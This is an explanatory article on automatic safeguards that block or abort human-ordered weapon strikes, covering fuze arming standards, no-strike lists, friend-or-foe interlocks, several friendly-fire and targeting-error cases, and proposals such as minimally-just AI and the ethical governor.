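# Autonomous Safeguards on Weapons Under Human Command

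## What a safeguard does in a weapon that a person commands

An autonomous safeguard on a weapon is an automatic function that can block, abort or correct an action a person has ordered, but cannot choose a target or start an attack. It may sit in the weapon or in the fire-control system, the equipment that aims and fires it. Some safeguards are old and mechanical, such as the arming device that keeps a shell from exploding until it is clear of the gun. Others check by radio whether an approaching aircraft is friendly, or pull a jet out of a dive before it hits the ground. A newer idea, Galliott and Scholz's "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, is a narrow function that would call off an ordered strike if an unexpected protected object, such as a hospital, came into view.

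Most public argument about AI in weapons concerns machines that attack without a person's approval. With a safeguard, a person starts the attack and a machine can stop it. Safeguards are appealing because a function that can only hold fire cannot add to the killing, provided certain conditions are met. Much of the difficulty lies in stating those conditions.

### One strike, from detection to impact

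Safeguards can act at several stages of a strike. In a hypothetical example, a surveillance drone detects a truck parked beside a farm. During detection, software can compare the truck's coordinates with a no-strike list and flag a clinic two hundred metres down the road. During identification, analysts study the footage and conclude that the truck carries rockets. Some friendly vehicles carry transponders, so a radio query may reveal that the truck belongs to an ally. Before a commander decides to attack, software may estimate the reach of the blast and warn that the farmhouse lies inside it.

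A pilot dives toward a farm and presses the button that drops a guided bomb. If the aim point lies inside a no-fire zone, the fire-control computer can stop the signal before it reaches the bomb rack. If the jet is heading for the hillside behind the farm, the flight computer can take the controls for a few seconds, pull up and return them to the pilot. Once released, the bomb falls for perhaps half a minute, long enough for an ambulance to turn into the yard. A bomb with a camera and suitable software could steer itself into an empty field instead. At impact, the fuze can still keep the warhead from exploding, but it can't stop a quarter of a tonne of metal from hitting the yard.

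Later safeguards in this sequence have more information, but people have less time to check their output. The software that checks coordinates at detection has no information about the ambulance, but an analyst has an hour to look into whatever it flags. The camera on the bomb has the ambulance in view, but nobody has time to check whether it really is an ambulance, so a late safeguard has to be right without human help.

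The time available may also shrink. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report published by NDTV, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The planners who wrote the revision expect AI to shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle", the time between spotting a target and firing at it.

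### Who starts the attack and who can stop it

The term "human-supervised weapon" covers three arrangements. With a rifle, a tank gun or the bomb above, a person picks the target and fires. Other weapons search for targets but attack only after a person approves the target. A third group, mostly defences against incoming missiles, picks targets and fires on its own while a person watches and can stop it.

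Approving an attack and stopping one differ in practice when the person does nothing. If the radio link drops or the operator is looking at another screen, a weapon that needs approval does not attack, but one that attacks unless stopped goes ahead. In the second kind of weapon, the human does the restraining that a safeguard does elsewhere, and any automatic safeguard is one machine function restraining another.

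Military writers often describe a human as "in the loop" to approve or "on the loop" to supervise. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* notes that these are not agreed legal categories, and that the actual degree of control depends on the weapon's design, how a force deploys it and whether an operator can step in before the engagement.

The same hardware can belong to more than one group. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, an armed drone from the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone has identified a potential target, the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort.

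### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

The most widely used official definitions come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012 and replaced it with the present text in January 2023. Its main categories are these:

- An *autonomous weapon system* is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
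- An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is a kind of autonomous system whose design lets operators intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.
- A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

A weapon's category depends on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as long as the operator chooses what to attack. This category includes "fire and forget" missiles. It covers both weapons that a person fires and weapons that attack after approval, and corresponds roughly to "in the loop". A safeguard does not change a weapon's category, because it does not select targets.

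Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons do not, and neither do operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The directive does not cover unguided munitions, mines or munitions that an operator steers by hand, although each can carry a safeguard.

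A Department of Defense provision already calls for something close to a safeguard. Engagements should stay within a time frame, an area and other limits consistent with what commanders and operators intend, and a system that cannot do this must terminate the engagement or get further input from the operator. The weapon therefore needs the limits of the order in a form it can check, but the definitions are loose. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, while a model of tank does not. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm against such a formation twenty minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The department's text does not settle whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one, and until somebody decides, an engineer cannot specify when the safeguard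 should end the attack.

The definitions above use the 2023 wording, which may no longer be current. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to issue an updated directive, with annual reviews to follow. The Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) is dated 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the department met it.

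Officials describe Directive 3000.09 as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The phrase does not appear in the 2023 text, which permits autonomous weapons after review. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same correction about the 2012 version. The April 2026 targeting doctrine uses the phrase for current practice, but NDTV reports that its section on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If such systems are adopted, fewer weapons will fit the pattern of a machine restraining what a person orders.

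### The legal duties behind an order

The law of war supplies most of the standard for judging whether a safeguard should have stopped an attack. The rule of *distinction* allows attackers to direct force only at combatants, military objectives, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Even when the target is lawful, the rule of *proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Bombing the rocket truck may therefore be unlawful because of the family in the farmhouse, even if the truck is a lawful target.

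Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the steps attackers must take to follow these rules. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts distinction and proportionality as binding custom. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and has no special protection. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians, and must not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

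Even after deciding to attack, attackers must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military, that it has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. In the farm strike, the duty to verify falls mainly on the analysts and the commander, while the duty to cancel can still apply while the bomb is in the air.

Both duties are imprecise. States generally read "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. The treaty does not specify to whom something must become "apparent". A bomb's camera may capture an ambulance that no person sees, and whether Article 57 obliges states to fit software that would act on the image is a separate dispute. Either way, a commander has not verified a target just because the safeguard did not intervene.

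### What a safeguard does, and how firmly

Safeguards act on an order in four ways. They differ in what happens by default, when the safeguard sends no signal at all.

| Action | Default | In the farm strike |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold permission | Nothing fires or explodes | The fuze stays safe until the bomb has fallen clear of the jet |
| Block | The order goes through | The computer stops a release aimed into a no-fire zone |
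| Take control briefly | The pilot keeps flying | The flight computer pulls the jet up and returns the controls |
| Abort after launch | The bomb flies on to the target | The bomb steers into an empty field when an ambulance appears |

The default determines what happens when a safeguard fails. If the weapon needs permission from the safeguard and the safeguard's sensor fails, the weapon will not work when its crew needs it. If the safeguard instead works by blocking or aborting an attack, a sensor failure lets the attack proceed as if the weapon had no safeguard, and the crew may not know that the sensor has failed.

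Safeguards also differ in how much authority they have to stop an attack. At the weakest level, a machine only advises. The blast warning appears on the commander's screen, but the attack continues unless a person acts on it, so this is a safeguard only in a loose sense. A soft block stops the attack until the operator overrides it, and a hard block stops it with no option to override. The same recognition software could drive any of the three, with very different results. A soft block lets the operator correct the machine's mistakes but also override it when it is right, while a hard block prevents both.

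American policy leans toward the operator here, although nobody seems to have written it with safeguards in mind. The Department of Defense requires interfaces with clear procedures for trained operators to switch system functions on and off, which fits a soft block better than a hard one. When the White House ordered the update, it asked for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It also wants to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. On a plain reading, that condition rules out a hard block controlled by a manufacturer but could allow one specified by the military.

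### Missed blocks and false blocks

A safeguard can err by letting through an attack it was meant to stop (a *missed block*) or by stopping an attack that was lawful and intended (a *false block*).

Whether a safeguard has missed a block depends on what that safeguard is for. A friend-identification system that lets through a strike on a school has not missed a block, because it was not designed to protect schools. A weapon's safeguards can therefore miss no blocks even while its crew commits a massacre. Whether a block is false depends on both the law and the commander's intention. Both matter because an attack can be intended but unlawful, like the deliberate bombing of a clinic, or unintended without breaking the law of war, like many cases of fire on one's own troops.

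Some simple arithmetic shows how the errors trade off. Let *p* be the share of ordered attacks that the safeguard ought to stop, *m* the share of those that it misses, and *f* the share of sound attacks that it blocks by mistake. Let *H* be the average harm done by an attack that should have been stopped, and *C* the average harm done by a false block. If the crew behaves exactly as it would without the safeguard, the expected benefit per ordered attack is

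*p*(1 − *m*)*H* − (1 − *p*)*fC*.

Suppose, for illustration, that one order in a hundred is wrong, and that the safeguard catches 90 per cent of the wrong orders and falsely blocks 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 orders, it blocks 90 wrong ones and 495 right ones. It reduces total harm only if a wrongful attack does more than 5.5 times as much damage as a false block. A safeguard has to be more precise to help a more careful crew, because if the crew errs only once in a thousand orders, the threshold rises to about 55.

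### Why restraint looks safe, and where it is not

The case for safeguards rests on how restraining differs from attacking when the software fails. A faulty function that selects targets can direct force at somebody whom no person chose, while the worst a faulty safeguard can do directly is stop an attack, which leaves things as they would have been if nobody had ordered it. A person still answers for every attack that takes place. Someone who doubts that image recognition is good enough to choose targets can still accept this argument, because it requires less of the software.

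For the truck at the farm, *C* is often close to zero, because the pilot can come back tomorrow. It is far from zero for a defensive shot, because a weapon under attack has no safe state like that of a lift standing still. The belief that restraint can only help ignores this difference by setting *C* at zero in every case. Suppose a ship's crew tries to fire at an incoming missile, but the safeguard misclassifies the radar track as an airliner and blocks the launch. The missile hits the ship and kills sailors, even though the safeguard chose no target. Civilians can die in the same way if a safeguard wrongly blocks a battery that protects a city.

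The Department of Defense defines "failure" as any inability of a system to perform as intended, whether the cause is a coding error or an enemy decoy, so a false block counts as a failure. The department adds that minimising failure means cutting unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", and does not mean "never engaging targets". Its exemptions from senior review are consistent with this view. They cover operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for an operator to approve each shot, where a false block would lead to the most deaths.

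The asymmetry also weakens when the order is vague. If a pilot names one truck and a machine can only veto, the pilot has chosen the target. But if a commander orders fire on every vehicle in a valley and software vetoes all but three, the software has in effect chosen those three, even though all it did was block attacks. A strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, which killed three civilians, shows how little of the choice people may make. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Outlook India, Russian operators directed a drone toward the station and its software then selected the specific object to hit, apparently the propane tanks. That drone selected its own target and had no safeguard in the sense used here. But a veto applied to a broad enough order would leave people with about as much of the decision as those operators had, so the claim that a safeguard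 chooses no target holds only if a person has first chosen a definite one.

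## Blocking fire by fixed rules: arming devices, no-fire zones and friend identification

Weapons had devices that automatically blocked fire long before they had software. From 1915, German fighter pilots could shoot forward through their own propellers. The pilot chose the target and held down the trigger, and a cam on the engine let the machine gun fire only when no blade was in front of the muzzle.

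These safeguards follow fixed rules that designers set before battle. Each rule depends on a few measured or stored quantities. Four families of these safeguards are in wide use.

| Safeguard | Input | Rule | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arming device | Physical signs of launch | Stay safe until two independent signs appear | The warhead cannot explode | A lock sticks, or an accident resembles a launch |
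| Firing cut-out | Direction of the barrel | Do not fire in listed directions | The firing circuit stays open | Something new stands in a permitted direction |
| No-strike list or geofence | Coordinates of the aim point | Do not attack inside a listed area | A warning or a blocked release | An entry is missing, misplaced or out of date |
| Friend identification | A coded radio reply | Do not fire at a contact that replies correctly | A blocked launch | A friend's reply never registers |

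### Arming devices

Shells must not explode when loaders drop them or trucks jolt them along bad roads. In many designs, a metal barrier inside the fuze separates a small, sensitive explosive from the main charge, and two locks hold the barrier in place. When a gun fires the shell, the acceleration releases one lock and the spin from the rifled barrel releases the other. The barrier moves aside after a short delay, when the shell is well clear of the crew.

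Fuzes of the First World War mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off by accident. *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a briefing for fuze engineers, dates the requirement for two independent arming conditions to the Second World War, and notes that most of the safety requirements exist because soldiers and civilians died.

American fuze designers now follow MIL-STD-1316, whose NATO counterpart is STANAG 4187. MIL-STD-1316 requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent unintended arming. The two must respond to different physical conditions, at least one of which must arise after launch begins. Designers should avoid relying on any condition the fuze might encounter before launch, such as a jolt no harder than a fall from a truck would cause.

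The standard is strict about what counts as a sign of launch. *Fuze Safety Design Quiz*, a set of training slides, presents a missile whose guidance computer sends the fuze a message that it has measured ten times the force of gravity for eight seconds after the launch signal. The slides reject this design, even though hardly anything in a warehouse could produce that acceleration. One objection is that the fuze relies on another computer's message instead of sensing the acceleration directly, and a software fault could send the same message while the missile is on its rack. Another is that a launch signal is an event and not a physical environment.

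*MIL-STD-1316E*, since replaced by *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017), gives the numerical limits. Until somebody intentionally starts the arming sequence, no more than one fuze in a million may arm or detonate. For a shell still in the gun barrel, the limit on unwanted arming is one in ten thousand. Engineers must calculate these rates, then verify them by test and analysis as far as practical.

The standard requires the locks to be independent because a shared cause of failure makes it much more likely that both will fail. Suppose each of two locks fails in one fuze in a thousand. If the failures are unrelated, both locks fail in one fuze in a million. But if one in a hundred of each lock's failures has a cause that defeats both, such as a corroded batch of metal, both fail in about one fuze in a hundred thousand. That is ten times the limit, even though each lock's own failure rate is unchanged.

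Some electronic fuzes have no moving barrier and use switches to keep electrical energy from the detonator. For many of these designs, Revision F requires at least three such breaks in the path, controlled by at least two separate logic devices. One break must work dynamically. In practice, a circuit has to keep switching it on and off before energy can pass, so a part stuck in either position cannot arm the fuze. *Proving Fuze Safety* warns that failures become less obvious as designs grow more complex.

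These precautions cause some duds. A shell whose lock sticks lands unexploded, which makes it a false block. The gunner has more shells and may hardly notice, but the dud could explode when a farmer ploughs the field ten years later. This is one reason some munitions also carry self-destruct devices.

### The always/never conflict in nuclear weapons

An army can tolerate some duds among its shells, but nuclear weapons must be designed to always work when the proper authority orders it and never work otherwise. American requirements dating from 1968 limit the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and to one in a million for each accident, such as a crash or a fire.

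The demands conflict because every lock added to prevent accidental detonation can also stick when a launch is ordered. Suppose, for illustration, that each lock fails to hold once in a thousand accidents and fails to open once in two hundred launches. With two independent locks, the chance of detonation per accident is one in a million, and about 1 per cent of launches end in a dud. A third lock lowers the first figure to one in a billion and raises the second to about 1.5 per cent. Each added lock divides the risk of accidental detonation by a thousand and adds only about half a percentage point to the risk of a dud, which is a very good trade-off as long as the locks are independent.

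Real locks can be much worse than that. The W47, a warhead for the Polaris submarine missile, had a neutron-absorbing wire in its core to prevent a chain reaction in an accident. A motor was supposed to pull the wire out before use, but the wire grew brittle with age and could break or jam. By the mid-1960s, engineers suspected that a large share of the warheads would not work, and a submarine's crew would have had no way to tell.

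The opposite failure nearly happened at Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up in the air and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One bomb's fall produced many of the physical signs of an ordered release: safety rods pulled out, timers ran and a parachute opened. The bomb did not detonate, largely because a switch the crew controlled from the cockpit was still set to safe.

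A device that senses release therefore cannot establish that anyone ordered the release. Later American warheads also need a distinctive electrical signal that stray current is very unlikely to produce, and many need a code that the crew lacks until higher command sends it. These warheads contain parts that fail early in a fire and leave the weapon inert. A designer who favours "never" in this way relies on the code arriving with the order.

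### Firing cut-outs

A ship's deck gun can turn far enough to hit the ship's own mast. To prevent this, a firing cut-out compares the gun's bearing and elevation with a map of forbidden directions and breaks the firing circuit if the barrel points in one of them. The gun can keep following a target across the forbidden arc and resume firing on the other side. Older mounts used a metal cam cut to the outline of the ship, and gun turrets on Second World War bombers had similar devices to keep gunners from hitting their own aircraft's tail. Newer mounts store the ship's outline in software.

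Cut-outs are among the easiest safeguards to check. A crew can swing the unloaded gun through its full arc and confirm that the circuit opens where it should. The result no longer holds if the angle sensor slips, or if a shipyard installs a new antenna and nobody updates the map.

A map of a ship's own structure does not show nearby ships, however carefully the map is checked. During an exercise in October 1989, a Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots at incoming missiles, destroyed a target drone from the deck of the USS El Paso. It then fired again at the falling drone and hit the bridge of the USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer. Hall (2017), then an analyst on the American Joint Staff, wanted more autonomy in the force, but in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* he cites the track record of such defences as a reason to fit safeguards against friendly fire and premature shots.

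False blocks can be harmful here too. If a missile approaches through the blocked arc, the gun cannot fire at it until the ship turns or the missile leaves the arc. Navies accept this because the arc is fixed relative to the ship and they know exactly where it is, so they can place a second gun to cover it or train captains to turn the ship.

### No-strike lists and geofences

A cut-out's forbidden zones are set relative to the weapon, while those on a no-strike list are fixed places on the map. Staff list the locations of sites such as hospitals, schools, embassies and places of worship, and software checks each proposed aim point against the list. A geofence applies the same idea using a boundary that a drone will not cross, or an area where a fire-control computer will not release a bomb. The comparison is simple geometry, and any error probably comes from the coordinates.

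Suppose planners want no bomb to land within 100 metres of a clinic, but the clinic's listed position may be wrong by up to 50 metres. To be sure of covering the real building, they have to block fire within 150 metres of the listed position. This makes the blocked area two and a quarter times as large and increases the number of lawful targets inside it by roughly the same factor. Better surveying reduces both missed and false blocks, which moving the boundary cannot do.

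Widening a no-fire zone does not protect a building that is far from its recorded location. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence staff mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases meant to prevent such a strike did not list the embassy at its current address, although it had moved there about three years earlier. Even a correct entry protects a building only if the crew or the weapon checks it. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, although the hospital was on the no-strike list.

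### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

American responsibility for the strike is well supported. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the Trump administration first tried to blame Iranian forces, but weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. A UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.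 "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in court, and the mission's report is not binding.

The Pentagon has published no findings on the cause of the Iran school strike. Lawmakers demanded them in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the inquiry had been all but complete for several months, though the Pentagon still called it "ongoing". Most of what the public has heard about the cause comes from current and former officials who spoke to Bloomberg News, largely without giving their names.

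Those officials describe a record-keeping failure. The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. Commercial satellite images show walls and entrances separating it from the compound by about 2017, and a football pitch and brightly painted walls in 2018. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the building again in later years, but the main database still listed it as a military site.

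The Free Press Journal also relays an earlier New York Times report that targeting officials used images around seven years old in which the school did not appear. This fits poorly with the other details, because images of that age would date from about 2019, when commercial pictures already showed the pitch. The officials may have had older or poorer images, or may not have recognised what was in them, and only the unpublished report could settle which.

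The reports about AI concern the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff prepare targets. Officials told Bloomberg that some personnel at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it. Zee News reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. *AI, International Law, and the Minab Test* (Perez, 2026) suggested in April that an AI system trained on outdated data might have misidentified the target. Later accounts make that less likely, because the error was already in the database that both people and software consulted.

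On these accounts, staff at Central Command believed that a tool for assembling targets was also a safeguard. A real no-strike check might not have saved the school either. If its list came from the same database, the check would have compared one wrong entry with another and found no conflict. Fuze engineers would call this a common cause of failure in two locks. An independent check would have needed another source, such as current commercial imagery, a public map or a person assigned to look.

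The military had employed civilian-harm specialists, who map where civilians live and work and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. But the Pentagon had cut their numbers, and none of them reviewed the Minab site, according to officials quoted in the Bloomberg report, as cited by Zee News. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven had helped cut preparation from hours to minutes. Perez, a legal scholar, sees the Minab strike chiefly as a breach of the duty to verify a target, and points out that news organisations quickly established the link between the school and the base.

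Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags anything that might disqualify a target. It has reportedly found some anomalies. Whether it would have flagged the Minab target depends on whether it searches the separate system that held the analyst's 2019 note.

### Friend identification and the meaning of silence

In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ship or fighter sends a coded radio query to an aircraft, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft returns a coded reply. The current Western military version, Mode 5, encrypts the exchange and changes it over time so that an enemy cannot simply record a reply and play it back.

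According to Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a post on an unofficial naval history blog, this exchange also works as a firing interlock in an American cruiser's air defence. By its account, the query goes out automatically before any missile launch, and the system will not let the ship shoot at a target that gives a valid reply.

A valid reply is strong evidence of a friend, but silence has many possible causes. The aircraft may be hostile, or it may be an airliner, which has no military codes. It may also be a friend whose transponder is broken, switched off or loaded with an expired key. The equipment that sent the query may also be faulty.

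How much silence should count depends on how well the equipment works. Let *q* be the share of approaching aircraft that are friendly, and *r* the chance that a friend's reply gets through. If no enemy can fake a reply, the chance that a silent aircraft is friendly is

*q*(1 − *r*) / [*q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)].

Near an aircraft carrier that is recovering its own jets, *q* might be 0.9. If 95 per cent of friendly replies get through, a silent aircraft has about a 31 per cent chance of being a friend. If the ship's receiver has failed, *r* is zero and the chance returns to 90 per cent, because silence then carries no information. The operator's screen may look the same in both cases.

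### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile hit one jet moments after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

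The Navy's investigation, released in redacted form in December 2025, found repeated faults in the equipment that should have marked the jets as friendly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes sailors who described stale IFF data, Mode 5 replies that did not appear on the display, and a failure to match IFF with the network that shares radar tracks between ships. Link 16, a datalink that friendly units use to report their positions, was also unreliable and had gone down for about three hours that evening. A helicopter landing on the cruiser had restricted the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the engagement.

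The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch had changed while the jets were returning and that the new operators had not heard that IFF was faulty. Other observers on the ship believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigators as describing the crew's "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. The ship had tagged the two jets as "unknown", and the crew mistook the first for an anti-ship missile like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been launching at the group. The battle watch captain gave no cease-fire order for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

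Station HYPO describes an interlock that blocks fire only when it receives a valid reply. If that description is correct, the interlock was not triggered because either no valid reply reached the cruiser or the cruiser's equipment lost the reply.

An interlock that blocked every launch while IFF was out of order would probably have saved the Super Hornet, but it would also have disarmed the cruiser during a missile attack, with thousands of sailors in the ships around it. A smaller change seems better. The system could test itself and display "no reply" and "IFF not working" differently, so that the captain would know which one he faced when deciding whether to fire. That would not have guaranteed a good decision. The investigation, as quoted by Task & Purpose, judged the captain's choice to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" because other information available to him pointed to friendly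 aircraft.

The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), treats the affair almost entirely as a human failure. It lists too little training together, too little forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group, and omits IFF. That explanation has some merit, since the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. But Navy officers told reporters, including TWZ, that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the fleet, so blaming only the crew would have left the same fault in other ships. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the system that links a warship's radar, computers and missiles.

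### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

In the largest friendly-fire loss of aircraft in the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March (local time), the war's third day. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) stated that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the fighters down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

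That wording suggested missiles fired from the ground, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky* cites a Wall Street Journal report that investigators were checking whether the identification system had worked and whether the Kuwaitis knew the F-15Es' planned routes. Heavy radar and jamming signals may also have disrupted communications, according to the same report.

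Valduga (2026) reported in September, in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, that the Congressional Research Service counts all three jets as friendly-fire losses. That confirms friendly fire but does not explain its cause, and neither government appears to have published findings. It is too early to call the Kuwait losses an IFF failure, because the replies may have failed, the pilot may not have checked, or his aircraft may have had no interlock to stop him. Air defence crews made related errors in 2003, when American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft.

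### Checkable rules and missing facts

The main strength of fixed rules is that people can inspect them. An engineer can list every combination of signals that arms a fuze and show that each includes every required sign of launch. A programmer can test points on both sides of a geofence. When such a safeguard fails, investigators can usually find out whether the rule or the input was wrong. Armed forces have accepted hard blocks in fuzes and gun mounts with little argument because these blocks do not require anyone to trust a machine's judgement.

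A simple rule may still depend on complicated equipment. On the Gettysburg, the rule "Do not fire at a contact that replies correctly" relied on complex IFF code to receive the reply, match it to a radar track and display the result.

Even perfect equipment cannot take account of facts that nobody has supplied. Hall makes this point about enemy deception, arguing that machines have no common sense or general frame of reference against which to measure faulty data. At Minab, the problem arose without any deception. A person who looked at the 2018 pictures might have wondered why a military site had a painted playground, but software that compares coordinates never uses the pictures.

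A fixed rule can at least check how old its data are. Software could refuse any target whose entry has not been reviewed for more than a year, though a commander who wanted 1,000 strikes in a day would probably press for an override. Staff reportedly looked at the Minab site again after 2019, so a rule based on the date of the last review might have allowed the strike, while one based on the date of the last image might have blocked it. A date check also would not protect an ambulance that turns into a targeted farmyard while the bomb is falling.

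## Recognising protected people and objects and aborting the strike

An ambulance that reaches the farmyard after the order goes out won't be on any list, so a safeguard has to watch the target while the weapon approaches. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) asked why a weapon with an advanced seeker, the sensor that guides it to the target, could not recognise a red cross and abort an ordered strike. The "minimally-just" in MinAI's full name distinguishes it from "maximally-just" designs, in which a machine would judge for itself whether an attack is right.

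### How MinAI would abort a strike

MinAI adds one function to an otherwise ordinary weapon:

1. People choose a target through their normal process and load the target data into the weapon.
2. As the weapon approaches, software searches the target area for a short, hard-coded list of things: protective symbols, protected sites, signs of surrender, and people who are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight because of wounds, sickness or capture.
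3. The software compares what it finds with the target data.
4. If it finds something protected that the planners did not expect, the weapon drops the order and follows a fail-safe instruction.
5. The weapon logs the event so that people can review it.

The software compares what it detects with the target data because protected things often stand near lawful targets. In the farm example, planners know about the clinic two hundred metres down the road and have judged that the blast will not reach it. If any red cross in view triggered an abort, the weapon could not strike any rocket truck parked within sight of the clinic. Let *E* be the protected things the planners listed as expected and *D* the ones the software detects. The weapon aborts only if *D* contains something that is not in *E*. *E* has to include positions as well as types, because otherwise the software could mistake the red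 cross on an arriving ambulance for the one on the clinic.

Another reason is that a hospital can lose its legal protection if the enemy uses it to carry out attacks and ignores a warning to stop. A commander with access to intelligence should judge whether that has happened, and a camera on a bomb does not provide enough information to revisit that judgement.

Galliott and Scholz give deception as the reason for letting planners list the protected symbols they expect at a target. If an enemy paints red crosses on an ammunition depot, planners who find out can list the crosses as expected, and the weapon will ignore them.

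The drawback is that MinAI aborts a strike only for protected people or objects that were not listed as expected. If intelligence staff wrongly conclude that a hospital has become a command post, they will list it as expected and the weapon will hit it. A unit that is tired of aborted strikes could also list every protected object in the district. The log would record this, but someone would have to review it to notice.

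### The ethical governor and the case for a narrower function

The best-known alternative is the "ethical governor" that the American roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues built for autonomous weapons. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes it as a separate module that intercepts any lethal action proposed by the weapon's planning software. It gathers information about the situation, puts it into logical form and tests the action against prohibitions and obligations taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement. The governor vetoes any action that breaks a prohibition or leaves an obligation unmet. If the action passes, the governor estimates the collateral damage, then looks for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to neutralise the target while doing the least other harm.

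Only the veto is a safeguard in the sense used here, because software that picks the weapon and the release position is helping to plan the attack. The action under review also came from a machine, whereas Galliott and Scholz describe MinAI as "an elementary suppressor of human-generated lethal action".

They argue that the narrower function is easier to build because it leaves out the hardest reasoning. Proportionality is the hardest to judge, because there is no common unit for civilian harm and military advantage, and the advantage may depend on plans that the commander has not loaded into the weapon. Checking a target against a list of forbidden ones takes much less interpretation.

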